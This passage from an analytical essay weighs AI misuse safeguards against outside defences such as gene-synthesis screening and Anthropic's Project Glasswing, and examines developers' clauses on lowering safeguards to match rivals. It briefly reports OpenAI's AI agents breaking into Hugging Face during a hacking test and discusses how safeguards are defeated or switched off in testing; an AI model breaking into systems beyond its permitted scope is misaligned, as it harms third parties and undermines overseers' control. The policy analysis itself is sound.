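Many hijackers, however, were not terrorists. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, collected 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003, with detailed information on 828 that took place before 1986. They tested whether the number of days between attempts changed after each new security measure. The rate of new hijackings by people without terrorist aims fell by about 63 percent after the combined introduction of metal detectors and other measures from early 1973.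 The economist William Landes had earlier estimated that without compulsory screening and a higher risk of arrest there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976, when 11 took place.

For terrorists, the estimated fall was about 47 percent, but with only 123 cases it was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of three-quarters to a rise of a sixth. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings, which is stronger than these figures allow. They acknowledge that the difference between the two groups is only weak evidence that terrorists respond less.

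The hijacking study didn't examine what blocked hijackers did next, but its categories suggest why many may have stopped. About a third of the attempts were by people who wanted to go to Cuba, and a kidnapping would not have got them there. A terrorist who wanted publicity had many other ways to get it. Whether blocked attackers switch therefore depends on whether something else would serve their purpose. For someone who wants technical advice, another AI model would serve very well.

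Safeguards may also deter more people when they are visible. Tighter screening of passengers in 1972 did not reduce hijackings of flights from American airports, and Dugan and colleagues suggest that the metal detectors worked better because the public could see them. A developer's announcement that it reports suspicious users to the police might deter some people who would not notice a filter.

Even terrorist groups did not all respond alike. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied only groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed the detectors, and tracked their methods, targets and weapons afterwards. They found a "complex set of displacement and diffusion effects". **Diffusion** here means that crime also falls where nobody added protection. In Enders and Sandler's results, for example, attacks on diplomats fell after the detectors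 were installed.

For AI, this evidence mostly supports the view that determined attackers switch. A group that switched from hijacking to kidnapping needed a new target, a new plan and somewhere to hide a hostage. An attacker refused by model A can ask model B the same question the same day. If terrorists often made the harder switch, attackers will probably switch between AI models too.

But switching to another method is different from switching to another model. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of killing 100,000 people with a virus, and safeguards on every capable model lead him to plant a bomb instead, with a 50 percent chance of killing 20. The number of attempted attacks would stay the same, but expected deaths would fall from 1,000 to 10. The finding that blocked terrorists do something else is therefore compatible with a large benefit from safeguards, if the alternative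 is less deadly. This argument gives much less support to a safeguard on one model when another model would help with the same virus.

### What blocked offenders do in general

Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009) examined more than 200 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, 102 of these allowed some check for displacement (crime moving elsewhere) or diffusion (crime also falling beyond the measure's target), for a total of 574 checks. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was consistent with either effect. They found signs of displacement in 26 percent of the checks and of diffusion in 27 percent.

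Those percentages are shares of checks, not of criminals who switched. A result "consistent with" displacement may have another cause, and a measure that displaces a few offenders can still stop many others. The Center recommends treating the figures only as a general guide. The 574 checks also came from just 102 evaluations, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, reached a similar conclusion about police operations in particular areas. They found that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that crime more often fell in the surrounding areas as well. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which catalogues such reviews, gives their review a confidence rating of "Low".

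It is uncertain whether any of this applies to terrorists. Freilich et al., in *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, counted more than 60 works that applied situational crime prevention to terrorism over about ten years, but wrote that its applicability "has yet to be systematically evaluated".

The crime figures probably overstate how many determined attackers would give up after a refusal. A burglar who finds a window locked may go home because the burglary was only worthwhile if it was easy, but someone who has spent months planning a mass killing has already accepted far greater trouble. A street criminal may also be unfamiliar with the next neighbourhood or unable to get there, whereas every AI model on the internet is equally close.

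They may be a better guide to people who act on impulse, such as an angry person who asks a chatbot about poisons and drops the idea when it refuses. A's safeguards can stop that person, whatever B offers. But a project that takes months requires persistence, so most people who drop it after one refusal would probably have failed anyway. This weakens the view that every safeguard adds protection, because the attackers a single developer is most likely to stop are the least likely to have succeeded. Stopping them reduces the risk by less than their number suggests.

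The mixed example leaves out the diffusion described in the crime research, which occurs partly because offenders don't know where the extra protection ends. Someone A refuses may assume that every chatbot refuses, or that the police now have his name, and never try B. A's safeguards would then reduce misuse of B. This effect would weaken as people learned which models were permissive.

Even skilled people may not know of a less restrictive model. The scientists whom Anthropic reported stopping may not have known of one, though nobody outside the companies can tell whether any of them had already tried one or switched to one afterwards.

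### Data that could settle the matter

The share of blocked attackers who go on to another model that helps them is unknown, and developers' misuse reports can't supply it alone. A company that finds a customer was also using a rival's model has shown that some people use several. But people who gave up leave no trace, and neither do those who moved to a model on their own computer, so a count of known cases could overstate or understate the share.

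A better method would track people who were blocked. Developers could compare coded identifiers for the accounts they ban over weapons requests, and count how many of the same people later approach another company. The count would be a minimum, since people can change their identity or download an open-weight model. Developers would also need a lawful way to share the identifiers, and would have to separate likely attackers from students and researchers blocked by mistake.

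A change in one company's safeguards could serve as another test, as the metal detectors did. If displacement is common, similar requests should rise at rival companies within days of a developer suddenly tightening a filter. One of the closed models that SecureBio tested became much stricter between May and July 2026, so other companies' records from that period might already show whether requests rose. Most of the people making those requests would be harmless, however, and would have less reason than attackers to persist.

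Researchers could also run an experiment in which participants do a harmless task that requires advice one well-known model refuses to give. Other models, some good and some poor, would remain available. The researchers would pay for success and record who switched, how long it took and whether each participant found a model that gave correct advice. If about half of the participants switched, researchers could estimate the share to within about 10 percentage points with 100 participants.

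If nearly all the paid volunteers found a capable substitute within an hour for a small payment, it would be hard to argue that determined attackers would fail to do so. But if many gave up, the result would be weak evidence about attackers with a far stronger motive. Varying the payment would help, because volunteers who stay with the first model even when the reward is large probably lack knowledge more than motivation, and a determined attacker may lack the same knowledge.

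## The view that defences outside the models matter more

If determined attackers usually find a capable model that helps them, it may be better to stop them at a later step. Attackers with good advice still need materials, equipment or a way into a computer network, and measures that stop them there work whichever model they used. People who take this view would put most of the money and political effort into checks on synthetic DNA orders, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines and fixes for faulty software.

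Let d be the share of attempts that outside defences stop, and n_i the net uplift of model i. The risk is then

R = (1 − d) × max n_i

In the three-model example, an outside defence that stops 90 percent of attempts lowers the risk from 4 points to 0.4. If someone then publishes an unguarded model with an uplift of 10, the risk rises to 1, compared with 10 without the defence. This assumes the new model doesn't also help attackers get around the defence, which is more plausible for a vaccine than for computer security.

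Several of these defences are close to best-shot goods. Once one team has developed a vaccine, other manufacturers can make it. When one laboratory identifies a new virus and publishes its genetic sequence, laboratories everywhere can develop tests. A programmer who repairs a flaw in a widely used program repairs it for every user who installs the new version.

However, only the invention follows the best-shot rule. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, but the first vaccines to pass large trials reached the public in December, after more than a million people had died. Factories then had to make the doses and clinics had to give them, and each country's effort counted separately in those steps.

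### Why a model may be the wrong place to stop misuse

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early version of the argument in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil. They compare trying to make an AI model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Their main reason is that a model rarely has information about the context it is used in. A request for a persuasive email about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether it comes from an accountant or a fraudster, and the fraudster won't explain his purpose. The operator of the recipient's email system can see the sender's address and the link in the message, so it is better placed to stop the fraud.

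The argument is weaker for mass-casualty weapons, because some requests are dangerous in almost any context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, accepts many of its points but objects to blanket statements. It argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that developers have to work out which is best in each case.

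Risk managers have paid less attention to defences outside the models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, divides measures that reduce risk into four levels: the training data, the model, the system built around it, and the wider ecosystem. Outside defences belong to the fourth level. The report mainly concerns what organisations that build and use AI can do, but most outside defences are run by others, such as health agencies, DNA suppliers and software maintainers. It lists unsolved problems without proposing solutions, and warns that an area with few listed problems may be one that researchers understand poorly.

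The case for outside defences is strongest where an attack has a physical chokepoint, a step that requires something a government or supplier can control. Someone who wants to make a pathogen may have to order DNA, use specialised equipment or obtain restricted materials. Checks at those points work about equally well against people who use closed models, open-weight models or no model at all. They also don't restrict public access to AI. Strict limits on access could concentrate the strongest models in a few companies, and outsiders would then know less about what those models can do.

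A chokepoint is useful only if the dangerous step leaves a trace and the authorities have time to act on it. A project that takes weeks and involves unusual purchases meets both conditions. If someone could do the same work quickly with ordinary supplies, only much more intrusive surveillance would catch them.

Hacking has hardly any physical chokepoints, since an attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. The defence outside the models therefore has to be secure software, and in 2026 one AI developer tried to make software more secure before attackers had models as strong as its own.

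### The early release of Claude Mythos Preview to defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not offer the model to the public. According to its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to large technology companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The aim was to repair the most important software before other developers released comparable models with weaker safeguards.

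This was an attempt at a best-shot defence, because it takes only one finder to get a flaw repaired for everyone. After a month, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Those repairs protect anyone who updates Firefox.

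Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic had partly explained the low number of patches by noting that many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public.

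That explanation has become less convincing with time. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects, and knew of repairs for 629 of them, or about 12 percent. Its models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws. The repair count leaves out any repairs that maintainers made without Anthropic noticing, but includes repairs that many users have yet to install.

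The figures also have some unexplained discrepancies. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared Anthropic's published records about five months into the project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he reports that the dashboard showed 421 repairs when the detailed ledger listed 202. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. In 18 cases, somebody had repaired the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

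A low repair rate matters more than it may seem, because an attacker needs only one flaw they can still exploit. Suppose a program has ten flaws and an attacker's model has an independent 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting each one.

| Flaws repaired | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 9 | 20% |
| 10 | 0% |

The first five repairs lower an attacker's chance of finding a flaw by 22 percentage points, and the last five lower it by 67. So although finding a flaw is a best-shot problem, securing a program is closer to a weakest-link problem, in which each flaw is a link. Repairing 12 percent of the flaws in every program would achieve little, while repairing all the flaws in an eighth of the programs would make those programs much safer.

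It is also unclear how much of the result depended on the restricted model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and finds that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws. Epoch is less sure that it was a large advance in finding them, because the programme also brought a surge in spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got five reports from Mythos Preview, and only one described a real security flaw, which was minor. If Epoch's doubt is justified, other defenders can do much of this work with models already on sale. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, a pace they managed mostly because they were fixing their own code and didn't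 have to wait for volunteers.

### How long the head start lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Within a month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed the attack.

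That comparison made the two models look closer than they were, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. When AISI tested a newer version, it completed the attack in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5, and finished a second simulation that no model had completed before. Epoch estimates that the version of Mythos Preview given to defenders was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability, with a 90 percent interval from three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

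UK AISI and CAISI reported that by July four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step attack, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards that customers face, so an attacker could not simply buy this ability. An attacker could download Kimi K3 less than four months after Anthropic's announcement, but it was much weaker at the hardest part of the work. In tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never got as far as running arbitrary code, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average.

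Mythos Preview's head start over open-weight models was longer than its head start over OpenAI, but probably still short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open-weight models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models of similar ability would appear between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

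The programme also reached few of the people who needed it. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, including suppliers of power, water and health care, but its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. The restriction that kept the model from attackers also kept it from nearly all defenders. In October Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

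Even a short lead may have been useful, because the repairs to Firefox and to the partners' own systems will still help when every attacker has a model as good as Mythos Preview. But the lead existed only because Anthropic withheld the model, which is itself a misuse safeguard.

### Gene-synthesis screening

Companies that make synthetic DNA to order are among the most important chokepoints for biological weapons. **Gene-synthesis screening** compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. It works whatever AI model the customer has used, so it looks like a good example of an outside defence. But customers can choose among many DNA suppliers, much as they can among AI models.

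Suppose an attacker's best model gives him 4 points, provided he can get the DNA he needs. Supplier X stops 90 percent of dangerous orders and supplier Y stops none. An attacker who knows this orders from Y, so the risk remains 4 points. Raising X's rate to 99 percent would change nothing, but the risk would fall to 0.4 points if Y adopted X's checks. Screening is therefore a weakest-link good among suppliers, even though it is a defence outside the models.

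Model safeguards and supplier controls still work better together than either does alone, because an attacker needs both advice and material. He will use the most helpful model and the least careful supplier, and the risk depends on the product of what the two let through. Strict supplier rules and model safeguards would therefore each help even if the other failed completely.

The usual estimate of screening coverage comes from an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen sequences and customers. It has long put their share at about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. The remaining 20 percent matters far more than its size suggests, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The estimate also covers only capacity, so it doesn't show how many suppliers are outside the consortium or whether members' checks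 work.

Audits suggest that the checks often fail. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders they should have flagged. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft found that screening software missed some dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The team worked with the software's makers to improve it, and the updated programs caught about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. As with filters for AI models, each supplier still has to install the update and act on the warnings.

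Rules have been slow to close the gap. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. It did not bind private buyers, and in May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, a deadline they missed. The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make checks compulsory for companies selling certain biotechnology products in the EU. At that point no general legal duty to screen was in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, and the Commission's proposal still needed the approval of the European Parliament and member governments.

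The weakest screening among suppliers is nevertheless easier to improve than the weakest safeguards among AI models. A DNA order, unlike a model download, needs a delivery address. Customs officers can stop a parcel, and regulators can inspect a factory and close it. People can copy published model weights without limit, but they cannot do the same with a supplier's output. Machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory weaken these advantages, because a few large suppliers no longer see every order.

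### The years before the defences are ready

Defenders of model safeguards reply that outside defences take years to build, and that attackers won't wait for them. Anthropic wrote in April that defending the world's computer infrastructure "might take years", while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. Safeguards on the strongest models create the adaptation buffers that Toner described, which are meant to fill this gap.

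An example shows how safeguards on models and defences outside them combine. Suppose that the strongest models would create 10 points of risk a month if nobody guarded them. Safeguards hold the risk at 4 points for 12 months, until someone publishes an equally strong open-weight model. An outside defence that stops 90 percent of attempts is ready after 24 months. The table adds up the monthly risk over 36 months.

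| Protection | Total risk (point-months) |
|---|---|
| None | 360 |
| Model safeguards only | 288 |
| Outside defence only | 252 |
| Both | 180 |

The outside defence prevents more risk than the safeguards, which supports the view that it matters more. But it does nothing in the first two years, while the safeguards prevent 72 point-months of risk, all in the first year. With both in place, two-thirds of the remaining risk falls in the second year, when the safeguards have lapsed and the defence isn't ready. Keeping the safeguards effective for one more month would remove 6 point-months, and finishing the defence one month sooner would remove 9.

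These results depend on the invented dates. If the outside defence took ten years, the safeguards would be the only protection for all three years. If open-weight models caught up after two months, the safeguards would prevent only 12 point-months, and protection would depend almost entirely on how soon the defence was ready. AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking is nearer to the second case, so companies and public services have good reason to take basic precautions now. AISI recommends regular security updates, strict control over who has access, careful configuration and full logging, none of which requires knowing which model an attacker will use.

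## Whether a developer may lower its safeguards to match a rival

Outside defences will take years to build, so for now the public depends on developers keeping their safeguards. Several developers have reserved the right to relax theirs if a rival guards a similar model less well. They reason that protection is only as strong as the weakest link, so stricter safeguards would then protect nobody.

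### Baselines for marginal risk

Developers rarely try to state a model's total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to estimate well. They usually assess its **marginal risk**, the risk it adds relative to a stated baseline. Williams and colleagues consider this sensible in general, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. The baseline may be a world without AI, the technology of an earlier year, the developer's own previous model or its competitors' models.

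Suppose a developer is about to release a model whose safeguards leave an attacker 5 points of net uplift. The table shows the marginal risk against each baseline, using invented figures for what the attacker could achieve without this model.

| Baseline | Attacker's chance without the new model | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 5 points |
| Models of 2023 | 0.5% | 4.5 points |
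| Developer's previous model | 4.5% | 0.5 points |
| Best competing model | 4% | 1 point |

An attacker who uses the new model succeeds 5 percent of the time in every row, yet the developer could truthfully say that the release adds anywhere from half a percentage point to 5 percentage points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, groups the baselines into two types. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available. The review finds that developers are inconsistent about which type they use.

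Few other industries let a company use a competitor's safety as its baseline. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This raises standards because the comparison is with the best current practice, whereas the AI developers' clauses refer to rivals with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had killed more people. They find a partial parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that several already study may add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict official oversight.

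### Anthropic's clause and its replacement

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The one exception that referred to competitors was narrow. In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

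In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this exception with a much broader one, which it kept in version 2.2 of May 2025. The new exception applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because the extra risk it caused would be "small". If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate.

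Under Version 2.2, Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed the threshold for weapons help by comparing what a novice could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. To decide whether it could relax the safeguards that the threshold required, Anthropic could compare itself with a competitor. A model could therefore cross the threshold and still qualify for weaker safeguards. Testers also had to show that attackers were very unlikely to get help that greatly increased their abilities "relative to other available tools", but Anthropic did not specify whether those tools included other companies' models.

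Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, no longer contains the clause on lowering safeguards. Regardless of what other developers do, the company promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters and access controls, for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.

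Anthropic may still compare itself with competitors when deciding whether to go ahead with a model. If it concludes that AI systems like its own create high risk across the industry, it may justify proceeding partly by arguing that its share of that risk is relatively low. It must then publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve.

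In the three-model example, suppose that A's successor could offer 30 points of help without safeguards, and that the same safeguards as A's leave 1.5 points available to an attacker, up from 0.5. An informed attacker would still prefer B, which leaves 4, so a comparison with competitors would show no added risk. A comparison with a fixed baseline would show that the help available from this developer had tripled. Under the current policy, Anthropic must also report the absolute level, which makes it harder to present only the comparison with competitors.

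An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors, and all of them strengthen Anthropic's protections. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay if necessary until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them. It will also make a serious effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor introduces and that Anthropic could copy at similar cost.

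The first two commitments cover only models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so they have little to do with today's risk of novices making weapons. None of the three covers the case the old clause addressed, a rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had no clause on competitors. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, says OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. The adjustment applies only to that area of capability, and OpenAI sets more conditions than Anthropic did. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that the change does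 not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. It announced the revision on 18 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. It also cites a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

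The old framework appears to have remained in use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, linked to the April 2025 update. On 30 October the company rated a new biology model by the same two levels, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Its *Safety* news page lists no new version between 7 October and 9 November. The clause on rivals is probably still in force in December 2026, but it is unclear whether the rewritten framework will keep it. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a section on deciding which systemic risks to accept, so the April 2025 text alone may not settle whether OpenAI can lower its safeguards to match a rival.

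OpenAI's conduct in 2026 has mostly gone in the opposite direction from the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI made these decisions mainly to keep control of its own models, so they are little evidence of how it would treat a misuse filter that a rival had made redundant.

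### A rival's safeguards and a rival's net uplift

Both clauses refer to a rival's safeguards, but an attacker cares about net uplift. A's matching level is 60 percent. This is the share of its uplift that A must deny to leave an attacker no more net uplift than its best competitor does. B denies only 50 percent, and C, the open-weight model, denies nothing. The table shows the results if A's developer lowers its safeguards to various levels. The last column assumes, as in the earlier case, that half the attackers stay with the model they started with.

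| Share A denies | What the level corresponds to | Risk if every attacker switches freely | Risk if half stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Current safeguards | 4 | 2.73 |
| 60% | Matching level | 4 | 3.95 |
| 55% | Slightly stricter than B | 4.5 | 4.38 |
| 50% | Same as B | 5 | 4.80 |
| 5% | Slightly stricter than C | 9.5 | 8.63 |

Anthropic's 2025 clause set no lower limit on safeguards except that the increase in risk would be small, and Anthropic did not define "small". If A's developer copied B's safeguards, it might consider the one extra point of risk small, even though that would raise the existing risk by a quarter.

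OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's would let A deny only 55 percent, which would make A the attacker's best option. If C crossed the High threshold too, denying 5 percent would satisfy it. The ban on meaningfully increasing overall risk should prevent both, so protection depends on the condition that is hardest to check. OpenAI could remove the problem by promising that its model would leave attackers less help than the rival's does, which for A means denying more than 60 percent.

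Even that promise would be too weak if some attackers don't switch. The last column shows the resulting increase, and Williams and colleagues doubt that the conditions for avoiding it are met.

Another difficulty is that OpenAI's clause applies when a rival's model reaches the same broad capability level as OpenAI's own, but two models rated High may differ greatly in uplift. A and B could both be High even though A offers a quarter more uplift. The clause would work best between models of equal uplift, where a developer matches its rival by denying the same share.

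### Comparisons inside the danger thresholds

As of October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six considered competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Four of these were Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Most of the four had no separate clause on relaxing safeguards and instead considered competitors' models earlier, when deciding how dangerous a model was or how well to protect it.

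Google DeepMind's clearest provision allows it to lower its recommended security against theft of a model's parameters if the model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This avoids the gap between A and B because it requires roughly equal capability. But a thief who steals A's parameters can remove its safeguards and get all 10 points, while a customer of a closed rival gets only what the rival's filter lets through. Weaker security is therefore harmless only if the comparable model is open-weight or its parameters are just as easy to steal.

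Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it had listed. A model reached Meta's critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. In the example, an attacker can already succeed with B 4 percent of the time, so A is not necessary. Meta could then classify an unguarded A as below the threshold even though it would raise the attacker's chance to 10 percent. On this reading the matching level doesn't matter, because the test depends only on whether the attack is possible without A. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the test, and Meta may have applied it less literally in practice.

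Microsoft considered how much a model adds to available tools and information, including open-weight models. If Microsoft compared A with C alone, A would add 7 points unguarded, and its safeguards would have to deny 70 percent of its uplift for it to add nothing. That is stricter than the 60 percent required by a comparison with B. Amazon looked for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search. If "existing tools" excludes AI models, the attacker's alternative provides no uplift in this example, so A's matching level is 100 percent. If the term includes B, the matching level is 60 percent.

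Outsiders can notice when a developer relaxes a safeguard, and OpenAI has promised to announce it if it does so. But a developer that decides its model is not dangerous by comparing it with a rival's never has to install the safeguard, so outsiders have no change to notice.

### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI used such a comparison when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. It deliberately made versions of the model as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with its own closed model o3 and other developers' open-weight models.

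The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High level in both fields. It might have raised biological capability slightly compared with the other open-weight models. OpenAI treated both results as support for publishing the model.

The comparison with o3 places gpt-oss below a fixed threshold, so it would support the release even if no other open-weight model existed. The comparison with other open-weight models measures the risk gpt-oss adds, which depends on what other developers had already published. If the first comparison is right, the second was hardly necessary, but a developer whose model was above the threshold would have only the second to support a release.

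The second argument is weaker than it looks because publication is permanent. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model with 3.3 points of uplift, slightly more than C's 3. While B leaves 4 points, the new model doesn't change the risk. If B's developer later denies 90 percent, the risk falls to 3.3 instead of 3, and no one can undo the difference. A comparison made on the day of release would show no added risk, even though the release limits how far later improvements can reduce it.

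### The case for matching

The clauses are reasonable in some situations. If an open-weight model offered as much uplift as A, an informed attacker could get the same help there, while A's developer would still pay for its filters and biologists would still have harmless questions refused. A rule against relaxing the filters would keep those burdens in place for almost no benefit, at least for attacks where the open-weight model helped as much as A.

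Careful developers also face commercial pressure. Williams and colleagues noted that none of the frameworks gave competitive disadvantage as a reason, but OpenAI has since been more open about it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Next Web puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring system at about 20 percent. That system monitors models during training, not customers, so the figure shows only that safety measures can be expensive.

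Anthropic argues more generally that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. This argument is much stronger for pauses than for filters. A company that pauses for a year may lose its place at the frontier, but one that keeps a biology filter running loses some computing power and some customers. Anthropic's current policy reflects this difference. The company no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations if others don't, but it does promise to keep its filters.

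A written clause may also be more honest than an unconditional promise that a company drops when it becomes a burden. In its clause, OpenAI states in advance what would have to happen before it lowers its safeguards, and commits to announcing the change. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, which suggests that unconditional promises don't always last.

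But a developer can relax its refusals for vetted scientists while keeping them for everyone else. OpenAI's new biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, uses the same trained parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions, and only organisations that OpenAI approves can use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, it refused 9.4 percent of the questions and Astra refused 29.2 percent, Infobae reports. Approved customers must limit access to authorised users and have qualified people review results before acting on them. This doesn't help an independent researcher whom no organisation will vouch for, but it weakens the case for relaxing refusals for the public.

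Strict safeguards can also bring commercial benefits. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and staff, prepare a company for future regulation and protect its name after an incident. They don't estimate the size of these benefits, and a company willing to lower its safeguards has presumably decided that the costs are greater.

### Checking a rival's model

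A developer that wants to lower its safeguards because a rival's are weaker has to establish how capable the rival's model is, how well it is guarded and how much the total risk would change. Capability is hard to judge even for a company's own model. Anthropic was uncertain about Claude Opus 4, for example. For a rival's model, a developer might have only published test scores, which may not be comparable and may overstate the model's abilities. Outsiders also can't see some safeguards, and others work differently but equally well.

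Judging safeguards has become somewhat easier since Williams and colleagues wrote in October 2025, because SecureBio and FAR.AI now publish comparisons. Those comparisons cover refusals and how hard safeguards are to defeat, but not uplift. They also go out of date quickly. A developer that relaxed its safeguards because one closed model scored low in SecureBio's May 2026 test would, by July, have been matching a weakness that no longer existed.

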